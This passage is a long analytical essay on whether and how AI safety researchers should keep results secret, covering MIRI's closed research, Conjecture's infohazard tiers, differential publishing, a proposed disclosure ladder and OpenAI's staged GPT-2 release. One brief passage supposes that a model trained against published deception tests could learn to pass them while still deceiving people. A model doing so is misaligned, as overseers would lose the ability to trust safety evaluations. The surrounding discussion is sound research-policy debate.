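Researchers' testimony can help show what they would have done without a piece of safety research, though people remember influences imperfectly. In the 2023 discussion on LessWrong, two participants considered a survey asking good machine learning engineers for the ten best things to read, to see whether they would often name Chris Olah's interpretability work. One thought the odds were about four to one against this and offered an even bet. The other noted that many university courses use Olah's articles, but wanted two-to-one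 odds before betting that engineers would often name them. The first thought the courses used the articles because they were interesting and well presented. Nobody appears to have run the survey.

Without such studies, people rely on rough estimates. One forum commenter guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. The commenter reasoned that even a tenth more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because they would get in each other's way and still need computing power. Another commenter objected that people worried about safety have had some of the field's most valuable ideas, citing human feedback as the main example. An average over all safety researchers is a poor guide to the effect of a few unusually influential papers.

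### Can anyone separate the two kinds of insight?

Some people doubt that any measurement could separate safety insights from capabilities insights, because they expect both to come from the same discoveries. The commenter who described a single technology tree thought researchers would often learn what an insight was good for only years after publishing it. Another argued that any interpretability tool that works will also be a debugging tool, like the ones engineers rely on in computer graphics, and so will speed up capabilities research.

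Hendrycks and Mazeika propose testing each method for its effect on both safety and capabilities. A commenter who agreed conceded that the two are hard to separate by conceptual analysis, but said that researchers could separate them by recording a score for each. The commenter asked for one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. Someone suggested the Hyena architecture, which was a fair example of interpretability's influence, though it is doubtful that Hyena was a major advance.

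*Temperature scaling* is a common way of correcting an overconfident model without changing its accuracy. Before the model turns its raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities, the developer divides them all by the same number. Suppose a model gives one answer a 95% chance and the only alternative 5%. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these to about 81% and 19%. If the model is right 81% of the time in such cases, its confidence is now correct. The arithmetic never changes the order of the answers, so the developer knows in advance that accuracy will stay the same.

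Even so, a company may find a well-calibrated model easier to sell, because customers can send low-confidence cases to a person. One commenter made this argument about honesty, saying that confident false statements were keeping companies from using AI in many products. Defenders of the criterion reply that commercial value differs from general capability, and that safer products speed up AI far less than direct work on capabilities does.

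The effects of RLHF on safety and capabilities are much harder to separate. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers, although it lost points on some academic tests, so a researcher who used those tests to measure capabilities would have found a safety gain and no capabilities gain. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire lists helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, and by that standard RLHF plainly advanced capabilities. The same measurements can therefore support either conclusion, depending on what the researcher decided beforehand to count as a capability, which is the kind of conceptual judgement that measurement was supposed to replace.

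Temperature scaling separates safety from capabilities exactly, so the strong claim that nobody can separate them is wrong. But measurement works best on narrow adjustments to a finished model. It is less conclusive for broad training methods, and provides almost no evidence about explanations that someone else may later turn into a method.

People who accept the measurements still disagree about how much spillover to allow. One commenter thought that a project with 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capabilities progress was better than a project with 1 unit of safety progress and none of capabilities, so a rule against all spillover would reject the better project. If the spillover cancels out 1 unit of safety progress, the first project has a net gain of 9 units and the second has a gain of 1. A defender of the rule agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what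 ultimately matters, but thought that researchers under competitive pressure would exaggerate the benefits of work they wanted to do anyway. If they overestimate every safety gain tenfold, the first project's actual net gain is zero and the second's is 0.1.

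## What secrecy costs safety research

By the earlier arithmetic, withholding research helps only if it slows safety research proportionally less than it slows capabilities research, and nobody has measured either effect. MIRI is the most useful case to study because it kept most of its results private from 2018 and later reported how the work had gone.

### Why MIRI closed

MIRI described its research as "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Much of the secret work was a search for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to today's method of training models by gradually and automatically adjusting their weights. MIRI hoped that systems built on these foundations would be easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal.

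Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued for secrecy partly because safety research might also advance capabilities. MIRI could not tell which of two kinds of insight it was going to find. Some insights are like interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It makes answers more trustworthy but never makes the calculation faster, so MIRI would want everyone to have an insight like that. Others are like probability theory, which can't identify pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to know what an idea might lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured delays that could be very long.

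This worry mattered most if powerful AI was a long way off. If existing methods were close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if timelines were short.

Another reason was that openness inhibited researchers. They knew that an idea about alignment might also help capabilities, so many avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. MIRI had even worried about whether it was safe to release logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, though it involved no practical engineering. MIRI did not want researchers to have "walls within their own heads", so the new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues before judging whether it was safe to share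 more widely.

Researchers told MIRI that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. This is only weak evidence that secrecy helps, because the retreats may have helped for other reasons. Two years later, MIRI wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to the retreats being novel and short.

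MIRI also kept its research private to save time. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders left less time for having new ones. Soares compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's journals, which took hundreds of pages to convey what he understood about electromagnetism. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the journals to a few equations. Soares also found that readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose, and concluded that outsiders would lose little from the secrecy.

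MIRI's concern was that the notes might speed up AI years later, after others had developed the ideas. This is compatible with thinking that outsiders could do little with the notes at first, though the two views seem at odds. But if the ideas took ten years to become dangerous, they might also help safety researchers during that time.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to find and assess recruits, get useful criticism from outside, and raise money from donors who could not see the work. It would also no longer help other researchers by sharing ideas as they came up, and keeping secrets would take effort. MIRI called these drawbacks substantial but still predicted that the policy would speed up its own research significantly.

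### How the research turned out

By December 2019 MIRI saw "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the main secret project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Soares did not list secrecy as a possible cause, though a shortage of outside critics could have contributed to poor execution or hidden flaws in the theory.

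MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments and the public that advanced AI was likely to cause human extinction, and by 2024 it expected policy and communication to take priority over research. It had concluded that no alignment research, open or secret, was likely to succeed in time.

The outcome is evidence against the hope that secrecy would speed up research enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the same project would have done better in public. Most attempts to find new foundations for a science fail, and MIRI had published theoretical research for years before 2018 without solving alignment. It still published some theory after 2018, but it described that work as unrepresentative of its research, so the published work can't be fairly compared with the withheld work. Outsiders also can't tell whether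 the policy prevented any harm, because they can't judge what an engineer could have done with ideas they haven't seen.

The policy has produced little of the data that Jack Clark mentioned to Axios, partly because it is hard to learn from a private failure. Outsiders know that the project disappointed the people who ran it, but Soares's three explanations have very different implications for anyone considering a similar project. A researcher should give up if the theory was wrong, but might succeed if MIRI carried it out badly.

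### A later team's experience

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue, describes secrecy in daily work. Kwa spent a year from September 2022 on a small team at MIRI that tried to understand how an idealised agent reasons about its goals. Soares mentored the team but withheld most of his detailed ideas because they were close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares thought that a good team could manage without these ideas, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

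Team members could share their own ideas but needed approval to share Soares's. They found it hard to tell the two apart, since the point of the project was to learn to think as Soares did. Having to work out which of their insights came from which of his discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later commented that the agreement left decisions about what to share to the judgement of one team member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the rest of the team had perhaps not realised this. If so, they held back partly because they were following a stricter rule than the one they had agreed to.

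When the team eventually described its work to Buck, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, Buck pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if they had come up earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise easy discoveries. Kwa thought the team had been too cautious, because it had too little evidence for its fear that its way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities.

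Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and had learned more in six months than at any other time, but judged that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Both thought that the team had needed more research experience and had communicated poorly with Soares, so secrecy was at most one problem among several. Its clearest harm was to delay Buck's criticism, which needed only a conversation.

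### Repeated work

The same dialogue contains an example of duplication. Kwa had joined partly in the hope that Soares understood ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them. Gillen tried to model an agent that could refine its picture of the world without changing its goals, and ran into a problem that had motivated some of MIRI's earlier work, including logical induction. He could recognise the problem because MIRI had published that work, whereas someone who rediscovered one of MIRI's secret results would have had no way of knowing that MIRI already had it.

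In 2018, a LessWrong user called TurnTrout raised the risk of duplicated work in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post that linked to the policy. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals and effects, said that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights, but that the policy might still be beneficial. If five groups need a result that takes six months to find, publishing it once one group has found it saves the other four up to 24 months of work in total.

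Some duplicated work is useful. Another commenter, John_Maxwell, cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the system acts on the majority's answer, since all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. Maxwell thought several independent safety teams might likewise avoid sharing a fatal flaw. But NASA benefits by comparing the three answers, which groups can't do if they never show each other their results.

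### Beginners and academics

Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. They were reading MIRI's papers to see whether they could do the work, and anyone who later joined would already have spent years thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Ben Pace thought keeping research private by default made sense for an organisation concerned only with its own research progress, but called it a very bad strategy for building a field.

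Secrecy can affect beginners even when nobody is hiding anything from them. Neel Nanda often saw unmentored newcomers to interpretability who were very stressed about accidentally advancing capabilities. Nanda thought this highly unproductive, because a first project without a mentor probably won't produce good research, let alone a capabilities advance. He thought beginners should concentrate on learning and on finding out whether they enjoy the work.

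Nanda and MIRI were both responding to people who avoid ideas because they fear where the ideas might lead. MIRI guaranteed privacy within a closed group. Nanda told beginners working alone, who have no such group to join, that the danger was too small to worry about. That advice is almost certainly right for a first project, but less so as a researcher gets better.

Another argument concerns researchers who already have careers. The University of Melbourne academic who wanted to recruit colleagues into interpretability argued that largely the same people can do alignment and capabilities research, and that they will publish one or the other. The academic doubted that alignment work could grow by several orders of magnitude without them. A field that asked academics and their students to keep their results private would recruit very few of them.

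Another commenter added that many experienced academics considered mechanistic interpretability too ambitious. Universities reward researchers for producing many well-cited papers, which pushes them toward problems they expect to solve. Published successes could persuade them that interpretability was one of those problems.

The recruitment argument is strongest for someone who would otherwise have made image recognition more accurate. But the academic also wanted to recruit from mathematics and physics, and was already recruiting students from those fields. If a mathematician who would otherwise have studied geometry publishes on interpretability, the paper does not replace a capabilities paper, so any help it gives to capabilities is extra. The safety work may still be worth that risk, but the claim that these people would have published something anyway does not justify it.

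### Tools that improve through use

A commenter on Soares's 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* thought that people underestimated how much secrecy harms research because they pictured interpretability as a search for one major theoretical insight. A small group might manage such a search in private. But interpretability also produces software, which gets better because people use it. Thousands of people improved PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building neural networks, by reporting bugs, adding options or making small corrections to the documentation. An interpretability package that came with PyTorch could improve in the same way.

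The commenter accepted that this would probably help capabilities. Looking five years ahead, they still preferred a world where capabilities are six months further along but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily, and does so, to one where AI is six months behind and nobody has the tools.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time is left. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away without the tools and 54 months away with them. The field then has to work about 11% faster to get as much done before the deadline, and good tools might well make that possible. If dangerous AI is only 12 months away, losing six months means the field has to work twice as fast. Someone who accepted the trade in 2023 and now expects dangerous AI within a year or two should want much stronger evidence that the tools speed up safety research.

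The comparison is also slightly unfair to secrecy because it assumes that there would be no tools without openness. A closed group could build its own, which would probably be worse but might also do less to speed up AI. The comparison should therefore weigh only how much better open tools are against how much more they might speed up AI. The argument also applies better to tools than to theories. An explanation of induction heads benefits from a few good critics, but it doesn't improve with each additional reader.

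### Checking safety claims

Secrecy is a more serious problem when researchers ask people to believe a conclusion, such as that a model is safe to release, but keep the evidence private. When they keep the whole discovery to themselves, nobody else has to rely on it. Navaie's pilot study, published in July 2026, suggests that outsiders rarely check even public work, since none of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four, the ones about attacking models or making them robust, reported adversarial or worst-case tests.

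None of the ten papers cited an outside check, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, with two people classifying each. The measure may also be too strict, because researchers usually publish before anyone has had a chance to repeat their work, and a paper can't cite later checks. There was no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers.

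All ten papers were public, so secrecy can't explain the missing checks. The field gives people little reward for checking published work. Many safety researchers also skip formal publication to save time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on how someone who expects AGI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." If outsiders seldom check published work, keeping a typical paper private prevents less checking than advocates of openness tend to assume. Secrecy still rules out outside checks in the few cases where they matter most.

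*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important claims come with the least evidence. Researchers who report a score on an ordinary image benchmark usually release the code and use a fixed set of test questions. But a company that says outside testers found no dangerous increase in its model's ability to help build weapons may describe the tests in a few sentences, without the procedure or the reason for its danger threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies, but it blacked out important sections, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its safety claims.

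Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper along with the evidence needed to test it, and make that evidence public unless this would create a real risk. A confidential panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes would examine any evidence too risky to publish. Authors who couldn't show the evidence even to the panel could still mention the claim as background, but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

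One objection is that companies would stop submitting such papers to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't satisfy even a confidential panel, that is informative about its claim. They also admit that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies. Their panel would start with at most five papers a year, so it would not review most safety claims, but the proposal counters the view that researchers must either publish dangerous details or ask for blind trust.

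### What a closed network could keep

The main reply is that researchers can share results with each other without sharing them with everyone. Soares wanted interpretability researchers to do this, and a commenter on LessWrong thought people overestimated how much they gained by publishing beyond a local group. The commenter suggested finding collaborators through invitation-only workshops, and expected this to do far less harm than attracting attention on Twitter.

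The reply is fairly convincing when it comes to catching errors. Suppose each casual reader of a paper has a 5% chance of noticing its central mistake. If they read independently, a dozen such readers will catch it 46% of the time and a hundred will catch it more than 99% of the time. A dozen expert critics with a 20% chance each will catch it 93% of the time, so a good memo list can do nearly as well as a large audience. The calculation fails if the experts all share an assumption that hides the mistake, which is more likely in a group whose members chose one another. A closed network therefore needs members who disagree with it, as Buck did with Kwa's team.

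A network can also prevent much duplicated work among its members. It helps beginners less, because they must show promise to be admitted, and they would normally learn how to do that from published research. It cannot reassure the public about a safety claim, because outsiders have no more reason to trust people close to the company than to trust the company itself.

Secrecy also gives power to whoever controls access. Kwa's team had to rely on Soares's judgement of which ideas were dangerous, though it hadn't seen most of them. One defence is that nobody has to accept such terms, and that people should trust someone with secret ideas only as far as that person's public writing and trusted acquaintances justify. This defence is more convincing for a small nonprofit than for a company that owns the most advanced models. According to Transformer, some safety researchers feel their work is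 less relevant without access to such models, so they may feel they have little choice but to accept a company's terms.

According to a related argument about government secrecy, an agency can advertise its early successes and hide its later decline, and so keep its support long after secrecy has started to damage its work. MIRI, by contrast, told its donors that its main project had largely failed, but they could not check that claim either.

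One commenter favoured a closed network but, when asked how it would work outside a single organisation, said they had no better idea than keeping results within one research group. That would not help independent researchers or small organisations with few colleagues to consult.

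## Rules for sharing research with some people and not others

Keeping results within a trusted group requires rules about who belongs, who can admit others and who settles disagreements. Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, published its rules in July 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had helped found EleutherAI, an open research community that had struggled to control how findings spread.

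### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that could speed up AGI, such as code that trains networks faster. Staff also could not tell outsiders that Conjecture was using or interested in a published technique for faster training, because this might draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture's staff marked every project as secret, private or public. Only people named in an access document were allowed to know about a secret project. A private project could be shared with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood, another alignment organisation. A public project could be shared with anyone. Where it could, Conjecture restricted whole projects instead of single ideas, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. This also hid some harmless material.

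Leahy himself served as infohazard coordinator, the one person with access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify any refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities started out secret.

Sharing research more widely was harder. To bring someone into a secret project, a member had to consult the project leader and then tell the whole team. Leahy decided if anyone objected, and otherwise could veto the newcomer only if he knew something the team didn't. To make a secret project private, Leahy and every member had to agree. To make a private project public, every member had to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and others for that role.

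Conjecture asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and threatened to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and explain the decision to the people who knew the secret. If Leahy was suspected, co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide instead, possibly with outside help.

A LessWrong commenter noticed that these rules make a secret harder to release as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of three agrees unanimously 73% of the time and a team of 20 only 12%. Another commenter worried that a busy coordinator would delay researchers by months in showing their work to useful critics. Someone else asked how to recognise an infohazard. The policy lists five examples but otherwise leaves this to the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator.

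### The chance of a leak

Conjecture justified its restrictions by arguing that secrets would leak if it shared them with the whole company. It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

Multiplying the chances assumes they are independent, which is unlikely among colleagues who share managers, training and chat software. If each person is 95% reliable but their behaviour is linked, the chance that all 30 keep quiet could be anything from 0, if one or two people leak every time, to 95%, if they either all keep the secret or all leak it.

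Something in between is more plausible. Suppose the company is equally likely to have good habits, which make each person 99% reliable, or bad ones, which make each person 91% reliable. The average is still 95%, but the chance of no leak rises from 21% to about 40%. The original calculation is therefore too pessimistic on average when people share habits, though a company with bad habits would have only a 6% chance of avoiding a leak.

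Conjecture noted that people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years, but its calculation doesn't specify a time period. If the 99% is each person's chance of keeping the secret for one year, the chance that all 30 keep it for ten years is about 5%.

If each person is 95% likely to keep a secret, telling five people instead of 30 raises the chance that it stays secret from 21% to 77%. If a company splits 30 people into six teams of five and gives each team its own secret, the chance that nothing leaks is still 21%, but one person's leak exposes only one project instead of all six.

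None of these percentages comes from data on how often researchers leak. Conjecture aimed to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage. It also recognised that secrecy could isolate people who socialised mostly with colleagues, and that isolated or stressed people were more likely to reveal secrets. One idea was to give a project team a trusted confidant who would know the work only in outline.

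### What Conjecture published, and what critics said

Conjecture still published some of its work under the policy. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) listed a paper on interpretability and a popular essay on how to think about language models, among other work. They judged that most of their efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and regretted spending so long on polish. They planned to publish rougher work sooner, while still keeping infohazards within the teams that needed them. Ben Pace, who had urged them to publish so that others could evaluate their ideas, was glad they had.

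Conjecture had also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that their staff could talk to each other without renegotiating trust each time. Many praised the policy, but according to Leahy and colleagues, none publicly committed to a similar one, and they knew of only one organisation that had done so privately.

In February 2023 Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its new main project. A research listing copied on Longterm Wiki describes the project as an attempt to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". That June, two anonymous critics complained in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that they could not properly assess the project because Conjecture was withholding details under its policy. They suggested that Conjecture show any dangerous details to a small pool of trusted researchers.

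The critics also argued that the policy gave Leahy too much power. Other staff might not know that some projects existed, so they could not tell whether the company was adding to the danger from AI. The critics pointed out that Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a military AI project, after employees protested, and employees can't protest work they haven't heard of. As the critics understood it, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the policy. They doubted that the policy would survive commercial pressure, partly because Leahy had changed position on releasing language models more than once.

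Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said it had discussed its strategy with about 15 people who recommended grants, and that this amounted to a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. Because the critics were anonymous, it is hard to know what interests they had, but anyone can check their main point against the policy, which gives only the coordinator access to everything. The critics admitted they did not know how much Conjecture was keeping from its own staff at the time.

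### Differential publishing

Conjecture's rules suit a company that can dismiss people who break them. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a looser approach, differential publishing, which an individual researcher can follow. They described four audiences, each larger than the last:

- A few people receive a private document. The author expects them to benefit from it and trusts them to keep it confidential.
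- Readers of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum see a public post. More of them care about alignment than in any other public audience.
- Academics, who seldom count blog posts as research, see a paper on arXiv.
- A conference paper reaches the widest and most mixed audience.

Authors first share a result through the private document if it could greatly help capabilities, but publish low-risk results widely from the start. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so a result could do much of its good before it was shared more widely. A wider audience mainly helps the field grow and brings the author citations.

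They considered foundational insights the riskiest results. They thought methods of detecting what a model has learned were less risky, and further evidence for a known finding was hardly risky at all.

They also gave a reason for secrecy unrelated to spillover. If developers train a model against every published test for deception, it may learn to pass those tests and still deceive people in ways nobody thought to test. Researchers who keep some tests unpublished will have a better idea of how the model will behave once people are using it.

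The proposal is vague about when a result should move to a larger audience. An author who is unsure should ask someone more senior, but the proposal sets no deadline and gives nobody the final say. The audiences also overlap. Many academics read Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, because a Twitter thread about it went viral. Moving a result from a private document to a forum post therefore deserves the most thought, since the author can't control who reads it after that.

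### Networks of people who promise secrecy

A researcher can send a private document only to people they know. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), the LessWrong user porby imagined an independent researcher who finds a trick that makes models safer but also much faster to train. The researcher has no trusted contacts in the field and fears telling the wrong person.

porby proposed a central hub that would accept anything from a question to a full paper with code, but let very few people read it. Readers would need explicit approval and would sign confidentiality contracts. A handful of people with wide access would look through what came in and advise researchers who couldn't see it themselves.

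porby put the idea to about a dozen people in the field. Some thought it might be useful, but it did not solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to coordinate it. porby also expected people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. Another user suggested a single shared workspace where every member could read everything, which would need less coordination but expose more to each member.

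Lucius, who contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, wanted vetting and non-disclosure agreements or, failing that, promises without legal force. Such promises deter leaks only because breaking them damages a person's reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough in a field as small as alignment, but it would deter people less in a field large enough for a leaker to find new colleagues. With non-disclosure agreements, AI companies might discourage their employees from joining because of the legal risks of having staff who had read a rival's confidential work.

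*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours bringing the best researchers into one central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". Its staff could share ideas freely without contracts between organisations, but everyone else's access to those ideas would depend on whom it hired.

None of these proposals settles whom to admit. People discussing the shared workspace asked whether to admit anyone who had passed a grantmaker's checks, rely on personal references, or judge applicants by their forum posts. Using the grantmaker's checks saves effort but repeats the grantmaker's mistakes. References favour people with good contacts, who need a network least. Leaks also become more likely as a network grows. If each of 200 members has an independent 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only about 13%.

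### The disclosure ladder

Outsiders may not know that a secret network or project is withholding anything, so they can't object. In the 2026 code for safety research, Navaie addresses this with four levels of disclosure. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the explanation of how a language model copies a name, including its hint that engineers could build the mechanism more efficiently.

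| Level | What the researchers release | The copying result |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, tests, overall results, a summary of the uncertainties, and data where the law allows | The full explanation |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material with dangerous details removed, and a recorded reason | The explanation without the hint |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will repeat or attack the work | The full explanation, to a few critics |
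| L3: delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk falls or safeguards exist | A notice now, and the explanation later |

The ladder separates evidence about safety from instructions for building something. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to manufacture the drug.

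A committee has to approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. A company can use its own safety team in place of the expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but it still has to name an outside reviewer if it claims the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Claims that a developer will use to justify releasing a model go to a permanent body that keeps minutes.

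The committee must record who could misuse the material, how they could do it, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would prevent it, which level applies, and when to review the decision. If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the review date and the kinds of material withheld.

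Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. This addresses the complaint that junior researchers have nowhere to appeal when a manager calls a result an infohazard. But Navaie presents the code as a proposal whose benefits are still unproven, and concedes that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid.

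### One result, three outcomes

Suppose a team of six at Conjecture had found the explanation of copying. The project could conceivably advance capabilities, so it would have started as secret. The six and Leahy could discuss it freely, though preferably not in writing. If each of the seven independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to make it private, there would be a 48% chance that they all agreed. They would still need the outsiders' approval to publish. People elsewhere would probably never learn that the result existed.

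Under differential publishing, the author would send a private document to perhaps a dozen interpretability researchers and ask whether the hint mattered. If they thought it didn't, the author would publish a forum post and then a paper. But interpretability researchers may be poor judges of what an engineer could do with the result. Those who build new architectures could best spot a more efficient design, but the author is trying to keep the result from them.

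Navaie's committee might well publish everything, since its form, like a dual-use review, covers misuse. If the members also counted faster AI progress as a harm, they could remove the hint or delay the paper, but the public log would then show that an interpretability team had found something worth hiding about model design. Conjecture's policy treats such a clue as dangerous in itself. Navaie accepts the risk because nobody could contest the decision without a record.

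### Favouritism, conflicts of interest and work not worth doing

Access to private research helps people's careers because they can build on promising ideas before others hear about them. Whoever controls the list of recipients can therefore reward friends or keep out critics without admitting it. Under Conjecture's rules, Leahy's veto was supposed to rest on private information, which the team could not check. Differential publishing doesn't require a list, so excluded researchers may not know there was any research to ask for.

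The people who decide also have interests of their own. Leahy's company kept secrets but also needed revenue, and it could have used a withheld training method in its products. An academic who decides alone under differential publishing may want the citations that a paper would bring. Navaie's committee includes the lead researcher, who might use a restriction to hide weak results, though the other members must also put their names to the decision.

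Stephen Casper's advice in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* would avoid many of these problems. Casper thought it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish, because other people can misuse or copy even private work. The leak calculation supports this for large groups. In the earlier example, a finding gave safety researchers 3 units of useful work and set them back 4 if it reached capabilities researchers. Suppose a private group gets all 3 units, which is generous, and any leak causes the full loss. With 30 members who are each 95% reliable, the group should expect a net loss of about 0.1 units, so it would do slightly better to drop the project. With five members, it should expect a net gain of about 2.1 units.

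Casper allowed for exceptions, such as helping more cautious developers compete. porby worried about the opposite mistake, that researchers who avoid anything useful for capabilities will also avoid work that alignment needs, such as making models behave well in unfamiliar situations. One participant in the discussion of porby's hub had already dropped several lines of research because they had no safe way to share them.

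## How AI companies decided what to publish

An independent researcher may have nobody safe to tell about a risky result. A large AI company has lawyers, security staff and employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, so it can keep such a result private fairly easily. It can also profit from doing so, because a method that its competitors lack helps it sell a better model. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company is withholding research out of caution or for profit.

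### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to share its work. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It gave no commercial reason for publishing less. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

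OpenAI acted on this ten months later, when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a one-line prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the full model also seemed to add little danger, because people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version.

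Many machine learning researchers disliked OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its results hard to reproduce. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine *The Gradient*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which has done limited damage because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, said in June that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and decided that the field should get used to respecting such delays before a really dangerous model appeared. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

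OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model, the part of the work most useful to spammers, kept a model of that size from the general public for about six months. The delay did little to stop rival laboratories from using the work to advance capabilities, because the paper explained the idea most useful to them, which was that a larger model trained on more web text learns tasks nobody trained it to do.

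When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it again published a detailed paper, but it kept the weights private and sold access to the model through its own servers. It said this would pay for research and let it cut off customers who misused the model.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test scores but left out the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the bigger reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become the bigger one. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open in its early years.

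OpenAI did publish about 60 pages on GPT-4's dangers, which fits its charter's expectation that it would share more safety research. The dangers included "acceleration risk", the risk that releasing the model would speed up a race between developers. Companies seldom acknowledge officially that their own launch could do this kind of harm. OpenAI had asked forecasters what might reduce the risk, and they suggested delaying the release by another six months and launching the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

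### Anthropic

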